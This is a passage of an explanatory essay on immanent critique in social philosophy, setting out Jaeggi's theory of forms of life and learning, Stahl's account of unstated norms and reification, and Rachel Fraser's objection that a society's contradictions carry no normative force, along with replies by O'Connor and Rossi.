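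Krishnan (2025) makes the related argument that if we define learning without any idea of the human good, progressives and their opponents can both use the term "to describe almost any social change." Progressives, for example, want schools to teach that slavery is not open to debate and call the result learning, but they call it manipulation when campaigners for traditional wifehood use similar means to bring a fringe view into the mainstream.

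Jaeggi can answer that the two processes may differ in how they treat contrary experience. In passages from her book that Klement (2025) quotes in *Functional Learning as an Ideology of Modern Society?*, she requires that people can have conflicting experiences without the system blocking them. We could therefore ask whether wives who were unhappy in the traditional role could say so and leave. This test would catch many forms of manipulation, but it is less useful for judging between two movements that both listen to their members and still reach opposite conclusions.

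### Does Jaeggi assume progress?

A theory that judges societies by how they learn may seem to assume that history is moving in a particular direction. Susen raises this worry and adds that one group may see a change as learning while another sees it as a step backwards. Older theories of progress also ranked peoples by how far they had advanced, which helped Europeans justify ruling other peoples.

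Jaeggi replies that progress does not need a final goal. A hiker measures progress by the distance left to the summit, but the wheel was progress even though its inventor was not working toward the racing car. People solve the problem in front of them, their solution creates another, and nobody knows where this will end. She thinks progress is never guaranteed and is usually less likely than no progress. Pinkard (2025), in *Forms of Life*, considers this view close to the deeper roots of Hegel's thought, which he reads as a conception of history without a final goal.

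This reply deals with the charge about a destination. On the ranking of peoples, Jaeggi says there may be many paths of progress, and that identifying a regression within European history does not automatically let us compare Europe with other places. She seems to have been more willing to compare in her earlier book, since LSE's *Book Review* (2019) reports that critics can evaluate forms of life by their different strategies for coping with problems.

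Susen's point about opposed groups is harder to answer, even within one society. Suppose a mill learns to spin the same amount of yarn with half the workers, and the surrounding town loses its main source of jobs. Klement thinks learning processes in different parts of a modern society will often conflict like this, and that Jaeggi needs an account of such conflicts. Jaeggi does say that an economic or technical advance that is bad for people is not progress. That rules out celebrating the mill's efficiency while ignoring the town, but it doesn't settle how many lost jobs would be too many.

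### Who decides that there is a crisis?

Jaeggi's critic starts from a crisis, and somebody has to judge when there is one. If the participants decide, the critic has no grounds to criticize slave-owners who are content. If critics decide, for instance by counting the hungry, they rely on a standard that does not depend on any particular form of life, such as that hunger is bad.

Jaeggi tries to avoid this choice by saying that contradictions are "simultaneously given and made". What people perceive as a problem depends on what their society has taught them to expect, but they cannot make the problem disappear by describing it differently. Farmers who call a drought a punishment from God can still run out of grain. Unemployment fits this account well, since an aristocrat could be proud of never having worked, whereas people who expect to earn their place are humiliated when nobody will hire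 them. The standard by which their idleness is a failure comes from their own society.

*Kritik von Lebensformen*, a review of the book's German original, raises the question of how people could give up a form of life if they see every problem through it. Jaeggi can point to the experience of failure. Like Hegel's believer in sense-certainty, people may discover, without first adopting somebody else's view, that their own attempts do not produce what they expected.

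Slavery remains the difficult case, because a slave-owning society can be stable for centuries. Jaeggi could say that such a society blocks learning, since it gives the slaves no way to make their experience count. But the slave-owners do not believe that it should count, so she would be holding them to a requirement they reject. She accepts that there are "criteria for the quality of this development that transcend context," but to keep her criticism immanent, she would have to show that the slave-owners' own practices depend on learning from their slaves. To some extent they do, since a planter who ignored a field hand's warning about blight could lose the harvest. But this does not give the planter a reason to listen to what slaves say about slavery.

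## How can a practice contain norms that nobody has stated?

Stahl argues that a practice contains a norm if its participants treat one another as entitled to object when somebody breaks it. None of them needs to have stated the norm, and they may even believe that they follow a different one. Jaeggi's method depends on such norms, and Testa objected that she infers them from the mere fact that we criticise practices. Stahl tries to show independently what it takes for such a norm to exist.

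Stahl puts three questions to any theory of immanent critique: how a practice can contain unstated norms, how a critic can find them, and why the people concerned should care about them. He starts with how such norms can exist, because a critic who can't say what an unstated norm is won't know where to look for one.

### Reinterpreting beliefs or watching what people do

Some theorists argue that the beliefs people already state commit them to norms they have not noticed. Stahl calls this approach hermeneutic, or interpretive, and includes in it Walzer and the philosophers Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre. In an essay for José M. Romero's German collection on immanent critique, he gives the example of progressive movements in the United States that saw themselves as bringing out the meaning of the Constitution afresh. Such critics do not have to claim special authority, since every member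 of the community is competent to say what its values mean.

But members will disagree about what their values mean, and the critic has to show that one interpretation is better than another. Stahl criticizes Walzer on this point and is also dissatisfied with Taylor's more developed answer. Taylor suggests that a new interpretation is an improvement if it expresses the values more fully, withstands objections better, or helps the practice to keep working. Stahl replies that each test depends on a value that the community may not share. Its members might prefer the interpretation closest to what their ancestors intended. They might also do better to replace a practice than to keep it working, as Taylor admits. The critic also cannot wait until everyone is convinced, because critics sometimes have to oppose powerful people who will never agree.

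Practice-based theorists look instead at how people deal with one another, and draw on social science as well as interpretation. They do not need to assume that everyone shares the same beliefs. They can also find norms that contradict the official account of a practice, which matters if the people in charge wrote that account. Stahl's main contemporary examples of practice-based theorists are Habermas and Honneth.

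### Habermas and the attempt to agree

In 1976, Habermas wrote that middle-class consciousness had been "thoroughly emptied of binding normative contents", so that critics had no ideals left to appeal to. Adorno had feared the same. In response, Habermas looked for norms in the practice of talking to one another to reach agreement, which people can hardly stop doing (*The Theory of Communicative Action*, 1981).

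Someone who talks in this way claims that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they mean it. Listeners can ask for reasons for any of these claims. Habermas argues that people who exchange reasons must accept certain rules, such as not arbitrarily excluding a speaker or an argument. Suppose a mill manager sends everyone who objects to the new shifts out of the room, then announces that the workers have discussed the shifts and agreed to them. He may not care about free discussion, but his announcement persuades people only if they think a real discussion took place. Liars similarly depend on listeners who expect people to mean what they say.

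To criticise modern society, Habermas distinguishes two ways people coordinate their actions. In families and public debate, they rely on agreement and on a background of shared meanings, which he calls the lifeworld. In markets and state administration, money and power coordinate what people do without requiring them to agree. Habermas accepts this within limits, but he objects when money and power take over activities that depend on mutual understanding. He calls this the colonisation of the lifeworld.

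In *Habermas and the Project of Immanent Critique*, Stahl objects that Habermas recognises only one source of norms, and so cannot ask whether people who work together come to expect things of one another that the market then frustrates. On this reading, the spinner has no workplace norm to appeal to, and Habermas can criticise the market only when it spreads into other parts of life. Habermas also describes the harm of colonisation mostly as a breakdown, in which institutions lose legitimacy and people's understanding of their lives becomes fragmented. Stahl reports in his reference entry on Habermas that this has led some readers to ask whether Habermas relies on an external standard, namely that breakdown is bad.

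In *Titus Stahl, Immanent Critique*, a review of Stahl's book, the philosopher Alexei Procyshyn thinks Stahl has misread Habermas and created these difficulties himself. Habermas said he had given up immanent critique. Procyshyn, following Geuss, takes him to argue that anyone who communicates has to make certain assumptions, whatever practices they belong to. If so, Habermas was never trying to list the norms that particular practices contain.

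Stahl can answer part of this. Habermas's rejection of appeals to declared ideals in 1976 does not rule out looking for norms in what people do, and he later wrote of a "potential for critique built into communicative action itself". Stahl also points out that Habermas connects the force of these norms with modern societies, where tradition no longer settles what people accept. The objection about breakdown does not depend on whether Habermas counts as an immanent critic. If he condemns colonisation only for the damage it does, he has not shown that it violates the norms of communication.

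### Honneth and the experience of disrespect

Honneth thinks Habermas pays too much attention to the claims people make in argument, so he looks for norms in experiences of disrespect and the conflicts they cause. People feel disrespected when others deny them the recognition they have learned to expect from taking part in their practices. For example, a cleaner whose colleagues have never learned her name may feel insulted even if she has no theory of respect and nowhere to raise a complaint.

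Stahl finds it unclear where the claim to recognition comes from. If all human beings need recognition, whatever practices they live in, Honneth's standard depends on a theory of human nature, so the critic has brought it from outside the practice. Honneth could instead say that people cannot cooperate without recognising one another, but he would have to show this without relying on human nature. Either way, like Habermas, he has decided in advance that one kind of claim matters most, and he may overlook other kinds of norms. Stahl concludes that we first need to know what it is for a practice to contain any norm at all.

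### Why neither habit nor belief settles what a rule requires

Stahl approaches this question through the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's problem of what makes it true that somebody is following one rule and not another. Stahl's example is the word "sweet", which correctly describes a cake or a kind person but not the height of a building. The same problem arises when we ask which rule people in a queue are following.

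Suppose the customers of a bakery have always joined the back of the queue and stayed in line. One morning, a man leaves the queue to help a stranger carry a pram up steps, and a minute later returns to his old place. Has he broken the rule?

We can't work out which rule the customers follow from their past behaviour alone. Nobody has left the queue before, so their behaviour fits both a rule that anyone who leaves loses their place and a rule that people who leave for a good reason may come back. It even fits a rule that allows everyone to push in from next Tuesday. Any amount of past behaviour is compatible with endlessly many rules. We also couldn't learn from a description of what customers do that some of them were doing it wrong.

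Even if the customers have the rule "first come, first served" in their heads, it doesn't settle whether a man who came first, left and returned still counts as first. They could add that a short absence doesn't matter, but they would then need a rule about what counts as short, and another about how to apply that one. Nobody can think of every case in advance, and each new rule also needs interpreting.

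If whatever felt right to a customer were right, she could never make a mistake, and so she wouldn't be following a rule.

Yet people do follow rules, or their words would have no meaning. Stahl infers that following a rule must consist in something other than regular behaviour, a belief or a feeling. He admits that this does not yet prove that the answer lies in social practices, but he thinks it likely because language is a social institution. The argument does make unstated norms less mysterious, since anybody who speaks a language already depends on them.

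### The standing to object

Stahl adapts his solution from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. A community has a norm when each member recognises every other member as entitled to criticise them for violating it. Suppose the woman behind the returning man tells him to go to the back. If he says it is none of her business, he denies that she is entitled to criticise him. If he goes to the back, or explains that he was only helping with a pram, he accepts that she may hold him to a rule, even if he disagrees with her about what it requires.

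The other customers can also judge her objection. If one of them tells her to leave him alone because he was helping somebody, and she gives way, she has accepted a correction to her criticism. Stahl thinks that every such correction must itself be open to correction, so that nobody's verdict is final. In *Immanent Critique, Power, and Ideology*, Stahl (2013) writes that each reaction has only "default authority", which it loses if others do not accept it. The norm is therefore more than whatever most customers think today, because they may later decide that today's verdict was a mistake.

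People can acquire commitments in this way without noticing. Imagine that over several months, the customers let people return to their places after helping a stranger and rebuke anyone who complains, but send people to the back if they left to buy a newspaper. They would still state the rule as "first come, first served", but their reactions also commit them to the norm that nobody should lose out by helping others. A critic could use this norm to object to a sign saying that anyone who leaves the queue loses their place. The critic could also use it to criticize the customers themselves if they refused to let a woman back in because the man she had helped was drunk.

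However, rebukes are behaviour too, and they also fit more than one rule. The customers' reactions so far fit both a rule that protects people who help any stranger and one that protects only people who help respectable strangers. Stahl can reply that past reactions don't settle the matter by themselves, and that the customers settle new cases by objecting, answering and giving way. In his book, he adds shared commitments that determine whose interpretation becomes binding when people disagree. But if the customers have never had to deal with a drunk, there may be no fact yet about what their norm requires in that case. Critics often work on unsettled cases like this, so they sometimes propose how to extend a norm as well as report what it is.

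### What would count as evidence?

To find an unstated norm, a critic has to observe what people object to and how others respond, not just count how many people conform. A man who is always late but apologises every time accepts a norm of punctuality, and a woman who hands her purse to a robber does not accept that he was entitled to it. Stahl (2008), in *Institutional Power, Collective Acceptance, and Recognition*, says that people accept someone's authority to sanction them if they habitually let the sanction stand or do no more than question it.

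People may also let a sanction stand because they are afraid, and an observer could mistake their silence for agreement. Stahl's requirement that the authority be mutual helps to distinguish fear from agreement. If a foreman reprimands a spinner for ignoring his orders, and the other spinners also tell her off and accept the same from her, they probably share a norm of obeying him. If only the foreman objects, and the others cover for her, he can punish her but cannot rely on a norm among the workers, who may even have a norm against helping him.

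Stahl's own example concerns class. Sociologists often find that members of subordinate groups describe their own way of life in the dominant group's terms but treat one another according to quite different principles. Workers may call working-class culture inferior and still expect solidarity from each other. A researcher could test this by comparing what workers say in interviews with what they do after a strike. Workers might say that everyone should look after themselves, yet refuse to speak to colleagues who crossed the picket line. If those colleagues make excuses rather than object that it is nobody else's business, this is good evidence of a norm of solidarity. If they shrug off the treatment, and nobody minds who stays friends with them, it is evidence against one.

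The researcher must still use judgement as well as observation to decide which norm makes best sense of the reactions. Unlike in Taylor's method, the researcher interprets what people accept from one another, and the result may contradict even the best interpretation of their stated beliefs.

### A norm of discrimination

Stahl thinks that people who are committed to a norm in this way have a reason to follow it, unless other reasons outweigh it. He considers a community whose members say they believe in equality between men and women but treat women badly. Nobody objects when others do so, and some even approve. By Stahl's account, this community has an unstated norm of discrimination. But it seems absurd for a critic to urge its members to bring their beliefs into line with that norm.

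Stahl accepts that they have a reason to endorse discrimination openly, but calls it a very weak one, which moral and other reasons easily outweigh. Those other reasons can't come from the unstated norm, since it favours discrimination. They could come from the community's declared belief in equality, as in ordinary internal criticism, or from outside. The norms that a critic finds in a practice may therefore be better or worse than the ones people profess, and the critic needs some other way of telling which. Stahl himself says that his method can uncover possibilities for improvement but cannot establish what a community ought to do all things considered.

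### Is this still different from internal criticism?

Procyshyn doubts that Stahl can keep immanent critique separate from internal criticism. Walzer, Taylor and MacIntyre describe their work as internal or constructive criticism, yet Stahl counts them as immanent critics and then finds that they fail, which Procyshyn considers uncharitable. He also notes that Stahl ends up treating Honneth's idea of recognition as an ideal that works much like the central values of a tradition in Taylor's theory. If so, this also blurs the line between interpretive and practice-based approaches.

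The bakery supports Procyshyn's first doubt. A critic who tells the customers that they are committed to protecting people who help others may be telling them something new, but nothing about queuing prevents them from following that norm. Jaeggi's further condition, that the practice itself must frustrate the norm, separates immanent from internal criticism more clearly. An internal critic can use Stahl's account to discover norms that people have never stated, but an immanent critic must also show that the practice frustrates them. Stahl's work on reification comes closer to doing this.

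### Rules that people cannot treat as their own

Reification literally means turning something into a thing. Vervoort's *Towards a Critique of Reification as a Critique of Forms of Life* explains it as experiencing social arrangements as "thinglike entities" when they are in fact socially constructed. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács developed the idea from Marx in the 1920s. One of his examples is the journalist, who sells his own temperament and gift for expression as if they were parts of a mechanism with its own laws. Lukács hoped that the working class would recognise society as its own product and take control of it.

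Stahl (2011), in *Verdinglichung als Pathologie zweiter Ordnung* ("Reification as a Second-Order Pathology"), rejects this picture of society as having a single collective author. He explains reification through second-order norms, which govern how people may treat the norms of their practice. Violin makers, for example, have norms for making a good violin and second-order norms about who may teach, question or change those norms. In one workshop, the elders of a guild may guard the methods, while in another, every maker is free to experiment.

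On his account, some practices succeed by their own standards only if the people in them can treat the rules as something they have made and could change. Such a practice is reified when its second-order norms prevent them from doing so. People then encounter the results of their own rules as if they were facts of nature. This is more than an error in their thinking, because they have no legitimate way within the practice to act on a different view.

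Stahl's examples are schools and markets. To take part in school, pupils and teachers may have to treat "talent" and "achievement" as objective qualities, so an attempt to change the criteria for them looks like rule-breaking or nonsense. The market is supposed to be a sphere of individual autonomy, but buyers and sellers cannot debate its rules as part of buying and selling. Stahl cites a common criticism that they must even regard attempts to shape those rules from outside as distortions of the market.

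Chess players cannot change the rules during a game either, but chess is not reified, because being able to change them is not part of playing chess well. Stahl also does not demand that every rule always be open to question. He thinks a rule that is closed to question is a problem only when people dispute it, cannot live with it, or find that it conflicts with other norms or aims so badly that it threatens to break up the practice. He can also explain why reification is mainly a modern complaint. As more practices come to include the idea that rules bind us because we accept them, people become frustrated by closed rules that their ancestors might have taken for granted.

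In his book, Stahl calls this kind of criticism "immanent metacritique". Procyshyn finds the idea compelling because it lets a critic say that people hold the right values but have turned them into rules through an unacceptable process.

The school example is plausible where a pupil loses marks for arguing that an examination measures the wrong thing. But parents campaign against examinations, and examiners revise them. Stahl says that people need not be able to question a practice's rules from within it, as long as they can do so through another practice. By this test, many markets seem less reified than he suggests. Voters set minimum wages through parliaments, unions bargain with employers, and a shopper who supports a minimum wage breaks no rule of shopping. Some economists call such measures distortions. But to show that the market itself has a norm against them, a critic would need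 the kind of evidence Stahl's theory requires, such as traders who rebuke one another for supporting regulation and accept the rebuke.

### When power decides who may object

Power may also shape people so thoroughly that they never think of questioning certain authorities. Their mutual recognition would then help keep them subjected, and a critic who appealed to it might strengthen the power that produced it. Stahl raises this objection himself and replies that even a rule against raising certain objections exists only because the participants hold one another to it. He argues that in doing so they commit themselves to leaving every use of authority open to challenge. A practice that forbids objections therefore conflicts with the recognition its own rules depend on.

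This would be the kind of contradiction Jaeggi needs, but it is doubtful whether it applies to the slave-owners who caused her difficulty. A planter who teaches his slaves to read may accept a rebuke from other planters and rebuke them in turn. Answering to people he regards as his equals does not obviously commit him to answering to everyone who has to live under the rules. Stahl says that all participants in a practice have a claim to accept or reject its judgements, but the planter will deny that slaves are participants in this sense.

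Stahl could point out that planters did not treat slaves simply as things. They blamed slaves for stealing and lying, and so treated them as able to understand and follow norms. But a planter who blames a slave does not thereby accept that the slave may blame him, and mutual recognition requires each to accept blame from the other.

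## Why should a contradiction count against a society at all?

Fraser argues that immanent critics cannot explain what is wrong with a society that contradicts itself. She is willing to grant that a critic has found the society's norms by watching who accepts a rebuke from whom, and has proved that people who live by those norms bring about what the norms forbid.

Fraser sets three requirements for a successful immanent critique. First, it must have normative significance, which means showing that the world ought not to be as it is. Showing only that our norms are products of history, or that a supposedly neutral practice serves an elite, is not enough. Second, it must be about society, not just the individuals in it. Third, it must use no external standard. Fraser counts a standard as external to a society if its authority there doesn't depend on anything historically specific about that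 society. Critics may therefore propose a norm that nobody holds yet, provided they reached it by working out what was wrong with the old one.

Fraser's argument that no critique can meet all three requirements goes roughly like this:

1. An immanent critic tries to show that a society's norms are structurally self-undermining, meaning that adopting them gives rise to violations of them.
2. Adopting such a norm is a fault because it is incoherent. Whoever does it aims at something while making themselves less able to achieve it.
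3. Only agents have to be coherent in this way.
4. Societies and economies are not agents.
5. So a self-undermining norm is not in itself a fault in a society.
6. The critic can give some further reason why such norms are bad, for example that they make a society unstable. But she then has to explain why that reason counts, and she can't do so without an external standard.

### Why incoherence is a fault in John

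Fraser's example of incoherence is a man called John (not the latecomer in Stahl's example). He adopts conditionalization, a rule for changing one's beliefs in the light of evidence. If John thinks that there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, but an 80 per cent chance if the clouds are dark, then on learning that the clouds are dark he should raise his estimate to 80 per cent:

new probability of rain = old probability of rain, given dark clouds

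But adopting the rule makes John so nervous about changing his beliefs that he can't follow it. This is irrational, because he adopted the rule in order to conditionalize. Fraser allows an exception for people who frustrate one aim for the sake of another. For example, a woman who is saving for a house is not incoherent if she spends the deposit on her mother's operation.

It is hard to say the same about an economy. John adopts a rule because he means to follow it, but a norm does not come to govern an economy that way. Fraser thinks the claim that capitalism aims at accumulating capital "has the aura of metaphor".

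A defender could try to make the claim literal by defining a system's aim as whatever it produces when it is working normally. Fraser replies that a car engine normally produces heat and also contains a cooling system that reduces it. By this definition, the engine aims at heat and impairs its own ability to produce it, yet nothing is wrong with the engine. The definition also undermines Jaeggi's example of the society built around work, because if that society normally fails to give everyone a place, the definition implies that it never aimed to give everyone one.

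This rules out the definition, but a critic could choose a better one. An engine is for moving the car, not for making heat, and the cooling system helps it do that. An engine that seized up from its own heat after ten miles would be a bad engine, so something that isn't an agent can still be faulty because it defeats its own purpose. However, an engine gets its purpose from the people who build and drive cars, and its seizing up matters because it leaves somebody stranded. If societies are faulty in the same way, the critic has to say whose purposes they serve. The fault will then lie in what the society does to those people.

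### The expert panel and the opinion poll

Fraser's reason for thinking that only agents have to be coherent is a pair of cases from *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit. In one of them, a government asks three experts for advice on global warming. They vote on three propositions:

- P: Emissions from fossil fuels are above 6,500 million metric tons of carbon a year.
- If P, then Q: If emissions are above that threshold, Q is true.
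- Q: The global temperature will rise by at least 1.5 °C over the next three decades.

| | P | If P, then Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
| **Majority** | **True** | **True** | **False** |

Each expert is consistent. Expert 2 accepts that emissions are high but denies that they will cause so much warming, while Expert 3 accepts the link but denies that emissions are so high. Yet if the panel believes whatever most of its members believe, it believes P, believes that P leads to Q, and rejects Q. Fraser's intuition is that this combination is irrational and that the panel ought not to believe it.

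In the other case, a pollster asks members of the public the same questions and gets the same pattern of majorities. Fraser sees nothing wrong here as long as each person is consistent. She says the cases differ because the experts share a project, advising the government, which plausibly makes the panel an agent in its own right, whereas the people in the sample have no project in common. Fraser concludes that only agents are required to be coherent, and she thinks a capitalist economy is more like the sample than the panel.

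Two cases are not much evidence for a general rule, and both concern beliefs, whereas a practical contradiction concerns what people do. Suppose a country holds three referendums on its budget, one on raising spending, one on cutting taxes and one on balancing the budget. A third of the voters want higher spending and lower taxes, and don't mind the debt. Another third want higher spending and a balanced budget, and would pay more tax. The rest want lower taxes and a balanced budget, and would cut spending. All three proposals pass by two to one, and the country has three laws that it cannot obey together. Each voter is consistent, and together they are no more an agent than the people in the poll, but something has clearly gone wrong.

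Fraser could reply that the state is an agent and has to carry out these laws, or that the real fault is the trouble the laws cause for the people who live under them. Both replies are reasonable, but by giving the second, Fraser would concede that incoherent norms can be worse than incoherent poll answers, because people have to live by norms.

### Treating society as an agent

Hegel could have replied that societies are agents, or at least that they are not mindless, since he thought that social life has a kind of mind that doesn't depend on what individuals are conscious of. Fraser suspects that immanent critique still needs something like this, and admits that she has no conclusive argument against it. But even if the assumption were true, relying on it would make persuasion harder. Immanent critics hope to persuade people by starting from what they already believe, and a believer in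 merit who first has to accept that society is an agent will probably stop listening.

One argument for the assumption is that we hold society responsible for climate change, and only an agent can be responsible for anything. Fraser answers with the example of a remote mountain that many people climb, mostly without meeting. Together they have worn away the paths, although no single climber makes a noticeable difference. She says the climbers are collectively responsible for the erosion even though they don't form a single agent. It is clearer that they caused the erosion than that they are to blame for it, but neither claim requires them to have a group mind.

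A critic could instead locate the fault in the citizens. If people absorb their society's norms, a contradictory society might produce incoherent people, and incoherence is a fault in a person. Fraser objects that this would hardly be criticism of society, and that each expert was consistent even though the panel was not. The merit society seems similar, since its employers and parents can all behave coherently.

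In *Oppressive Forms of Life* (2024), Stahl lists what he thinks immanent critique must assume about society. Social arrangements must have constitutive norms that are at least partly independent of people's beliefs, and goals or functions that their own development can undermine. Their members must be able to become aware of the norms and judge by them. None of this requires a society to be an agent, so Stahl's version assumes less than the one Fraser attacks. But a seized engine also has a function that its own working has undermined, so Stahl still needs to explain why it matters when a society fails in this way.

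### Instability and disappointed expectations

A critic might concede that societies have no duty to be coherent, but say that contradictions are bad because of their effects. Fraser considers two. First, a contradictory society may be unstable. For example, capitalism would be unstable if it wears out the unpaid care it depends on, as Nancy Fraser (a different philosopher) argues. Second, a contradictory society may raise expectations it cannot meet, as when people who were promised a place in society through work are left unemployed. These are different complaints, since money and psychological help might keep the unemployed from rebelling without giving them what they expected.

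Rachel Fraser thinks both appeals face a dilemma. If the critic does not claim that societies *ought* to be stable, saying that contradictions make them unstable is not a criticism. If she does claim it, she relies on a principle, like any other critic, and has to explain why it is binding and how she knows.

The principles are doubtful anyway. If a slave-owning society's own norms were bringing about its collapse, the collapse would count against it under the principle of stability, even though most of us would welcome it. A planter whose slaves escape has also had an expectation disappointed, and he will think he was entitled to it. The critic therefore has to say which societies should last and which expectations deserve to be met, and she can't work that out from the contradiction alone.

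Adorno tried to do without principles. He held that "one ought not to torture" is true as an impulse, when we hear that torture is happening somewhere, but goes wrong as an abstract principle. Fraser replies that judgements about particular cases need authority too. The judgement "She should have answered that invitation in the third person" states no general principle, but it still gives the guest no reason to care. We are surely more certain about torture than about invitations. But torture would be wrong in any society, so the standard is external by Fraser's definition.

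### Can the society's own norms supply the reason?

Stahl thinks that people who are committed to a norm have at least some reason to follow it, though it may be a very weak one. If so, the critic needs no outside principle. Fraser's counterexample is someone who adopts, for no reason at all, a rule against wearing matching socks, and notices one morning that their socks match. She rejects the following inference:

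- This person ought not to hold the rule and also break it.
- This person holds the rule.
- Therefore this person ought to follow it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the person could resolve the contradiction just as well by dropping the rule as by changing the socks. It would follow only if the person *ought* to hold the rule, and nobody has given a reason for that. Stahl could say that societies, unlike the person with the socks, usually have reasons for their norms. Fraser answers that the critic then has to explain why those reasons have authority.

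The sock example is a serious problem for internal critics, who want people to live up to their norms, but less of one for immanent critics, who also want people to change the norms. If holding a norm leads people to break it, and they ought not to both hold it and break it, they have to change either the norm or the conditions under which holding it leads to breaking it. But this argument demands coherence. The critic can demand that of a person, but she still faces the question of whether she can demand it of a society.

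She could turn to constitutive norms, which seem to have a special authority over people. Someone building a house can hardly ask why it should matter that the house keeps out the rain. If stability were part of what it is to be a society, perhaps nobody could ask why a society should be stable. Against this, Fraser uses an objection by the philosopher David Enoch, who imagines someone who finds himself playing chess but has no reason to prefer it to "shmess", which is exactly like chess except that each player tries to get checkmated. If he tries to lose, he breaks a constitutive norm of chess but does nothing wrong. In the same way, we would need a reason to have a society rather than a "shmociety", which is just like a society but has no norm of stability.

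Jaeggi points out that we can't decline most social roles the way we can decline to play a game. Fraser replies with the example of the Handmaids in Margaret Atwood's novel, whose role requires them to submit to sex with their masters. A Handmaid may have no way out of the role, but it would not be wrong for her to resist, so a norm can be inescapable without being binding.

Some constitutive norms may bind people even if they don't take part in the practice. It may be part of friendship, for example, that people ought to have friends. But Fraser says that if this norm binds people whether or not they have friends, its authority can't come from their taking part in friendship. The norm would then be external in the sense that matters to her.

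Jaeggi raises a version of Enoch's question herself when she asks why, if a city falls short of the concept of a city, we find fault with the city instead of giving up the concept. She answers that such concepts stand for problems, and that a problem remains when people's way of dealing with it has failed. A city that has lost its public spaces has squandered something its inhabitants needed, rather than become a forest or a village, and they would still need what they lost if they called the place something else.

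This is a good reply to the comparison with chess, because nobody has to solve the problem of checkmating a king. But it relies on what the inhabitants need. Jaeggi makes a similar move in explaining how a good doctor differs from a good stone for a kitchen worktop. Doctors belong to a cooperative order in which it makes sense to say that it is good that there are doctors. That is the kind of further reason Enoch asked for. A skilled overseer of slaves also meets the standards of his role, but it is not good that there are overseers.

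Livia von Samson, whose thesis Jaeggi and Fraser supervise together, continued the discussion in a 2025 article, "Is Immanent Critique Possible?" She had presented it at a Berlin conference on constitutivism, the view that norms can get their authority from what an activity essentially is.

### Whose interests does the contradiction harm?

Michael O'Connor argues that criticism gets its force from the practical interests of people who live within a particular social system. A contradiction can therefore count against a society whether or not the society is an agent that could be irrational. A spinner who must keep selling her labour-power has reason to object to the arrangement even if nobody designed it and it has no aim.

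This is the natural thing to say about the stranded driver, and it answers the first half of Fraser's argument and partly answers the second. The spinner's interest in a secure job at a decent wage exists only in a society where people live by wages, so a critic who relies on it appeals to something historically specific. But her interest in having enough to eat would exist in any society, and a critic who relied on that alone would be using an external standard.

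But the mill owner has interests too, and some of them depend on the spinner having nowhere else to go. If the critic says that the spinner's interests should count for more, or that everybody's should count equally, the owner will ask why, and her answer will be a principle of justice. She can instead address only the people the system harms. This gives them a reason to change it, but it doesn't show that the society ought to be different in a sense that the owner must accept.

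O'Connor also says that immanent critics should be seen as finding the right charged words for a social reality, rather than as applying principles to facts. Those words change how people see that reality in a way that leads them to act. The remark "That's not really a doctor" works this way. A spinner who comes to see her contract as a kind of servitude may well join a union. But the owner will say that "servitude" is the wrong word, and to settle whether it fits, they would have to discuss what freedom requires.

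In his 2024 article, Stahl discusses forms of life in which a privileged group decides what counts as a problem. Such a form of life may last a long time without a crisis because nobody with influence notices the failure. Stahl concludes that critics must either appeal to a liberated state of affairs that they anticipate, or give up neutrality and side with the oppressed. Taking sides settles whose interests count, but the critic still needs a reason for choosing that side, since the planters' friends could side with the planters in the same way.

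Even if people's interests give criticism its force, contradictions still matter because only they show which changes would fail. A hungry spinner's interests give her a reason to object and to want change whether or not the wage contract defeats its own norms, but they don't show her which changes would fail. Fraser considers a similar approach the most promising option, in which critics keep the technique of finding contradictions but stop claiming that it supplies its own authority. She calls this a significant reduction in the tradition's ambitions.

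### Criticising beliefs instead of contradictions

In *A Comment on Immanent Critique, Ideology, and Power*, Enzo Rossi (2024) proposes that critique should become a *Wissenschaft* again, an inquiry judged mainly by whether its findings are true. He recommends radical realism, which he explains in *Fact-Centric Political Theory, Three Ways* (2023). Radical realists look for cases in which powerful people produce the beliefs that justify their own power. In a patriarchal society, for instance, people obey senior men because they believe that "father knows best", and they believe it because they were taught it by their fathers, who are unreliable judges of their own authority.

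Rossi treats this as a fault in how people form their beliefs and makes no moral claim about fathers. In *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell us About Politics* (2025), he draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is warranted if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Beliefs shaped by power often fail this test, because people reason towards conclusions that suit them and suppress criticism.

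This approach avoids Fraser's doubts about social agency because it does not start from the claim that contradictions are faults. Radical realists can criticise a society that is perfectly coherent. But they still need to say why norms of good reasoning bind anyone, and Fraser, an epistemologist, calls the assumption that these norms are more secure than moral ones "touching but bizarre". Rossi could reply with his own example. People who say that father knows best are making a claim about knowledge, so they can hardly say they don't care whether he knows. But this reply makes the criticism internal.

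It is also limited. A father who taught his children to trust him may still know best about the well. Slaves who never believed the planter had a right to own them gain little from learning that the belief is unwarranted. Radical realism gives no direct instructions, although Rossi thinks it supports flatter social structures, since people with much more power than others can distort what everybody believes.

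### Criticising an organisation and criticising a system

Fraser's argument is weakest when applied to organisations that are agents, such as firms, which have aims, people whose job is to pursue them, and procedures for changing course. She says herself that sprawling social orders look more like ecosystems than like "humans, corporations or clubs".

A hospital that wants to reduce medical errors might decide to dismiss any nurse who makes one. The nurses would then stop reporting their mistakes, nobody would learn from them, and the same errors would happen more often. The hospital would be in John's position, since its rule would defeat the purpose it was adopted for. We can call this a fault without an unusual theory of society, and the managers couldn't reply that hospitals have no aims.

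The people who run the hospital could also reply that it accepts some extra errors for the sake of another aim, such as satisfying its insurers, in which case it isn't incoherent. If they never cared about errors and adopted the rule for show, they are hypocrites. The critic therefore has to know the organisation's real aims, and its budget and promotions are probably better evidence of these than its mission statement.

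An agent's incoherence also shows only that something has to change. A gang of burglars might keep breaking into the same house twice because of its strict rule of silence. The gang is as incoherent as the hospital, but nobody else has a reason to want it to work better. Fraser makes a similar point about an assassin who knows she is a bad shot. She may still not know whether to take lessons, since she may be wrong to be an assassin at all. We want the hospital to change its rule and keep its aim because patients' lives matter. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgement, but it doesn't come from the contradiction.

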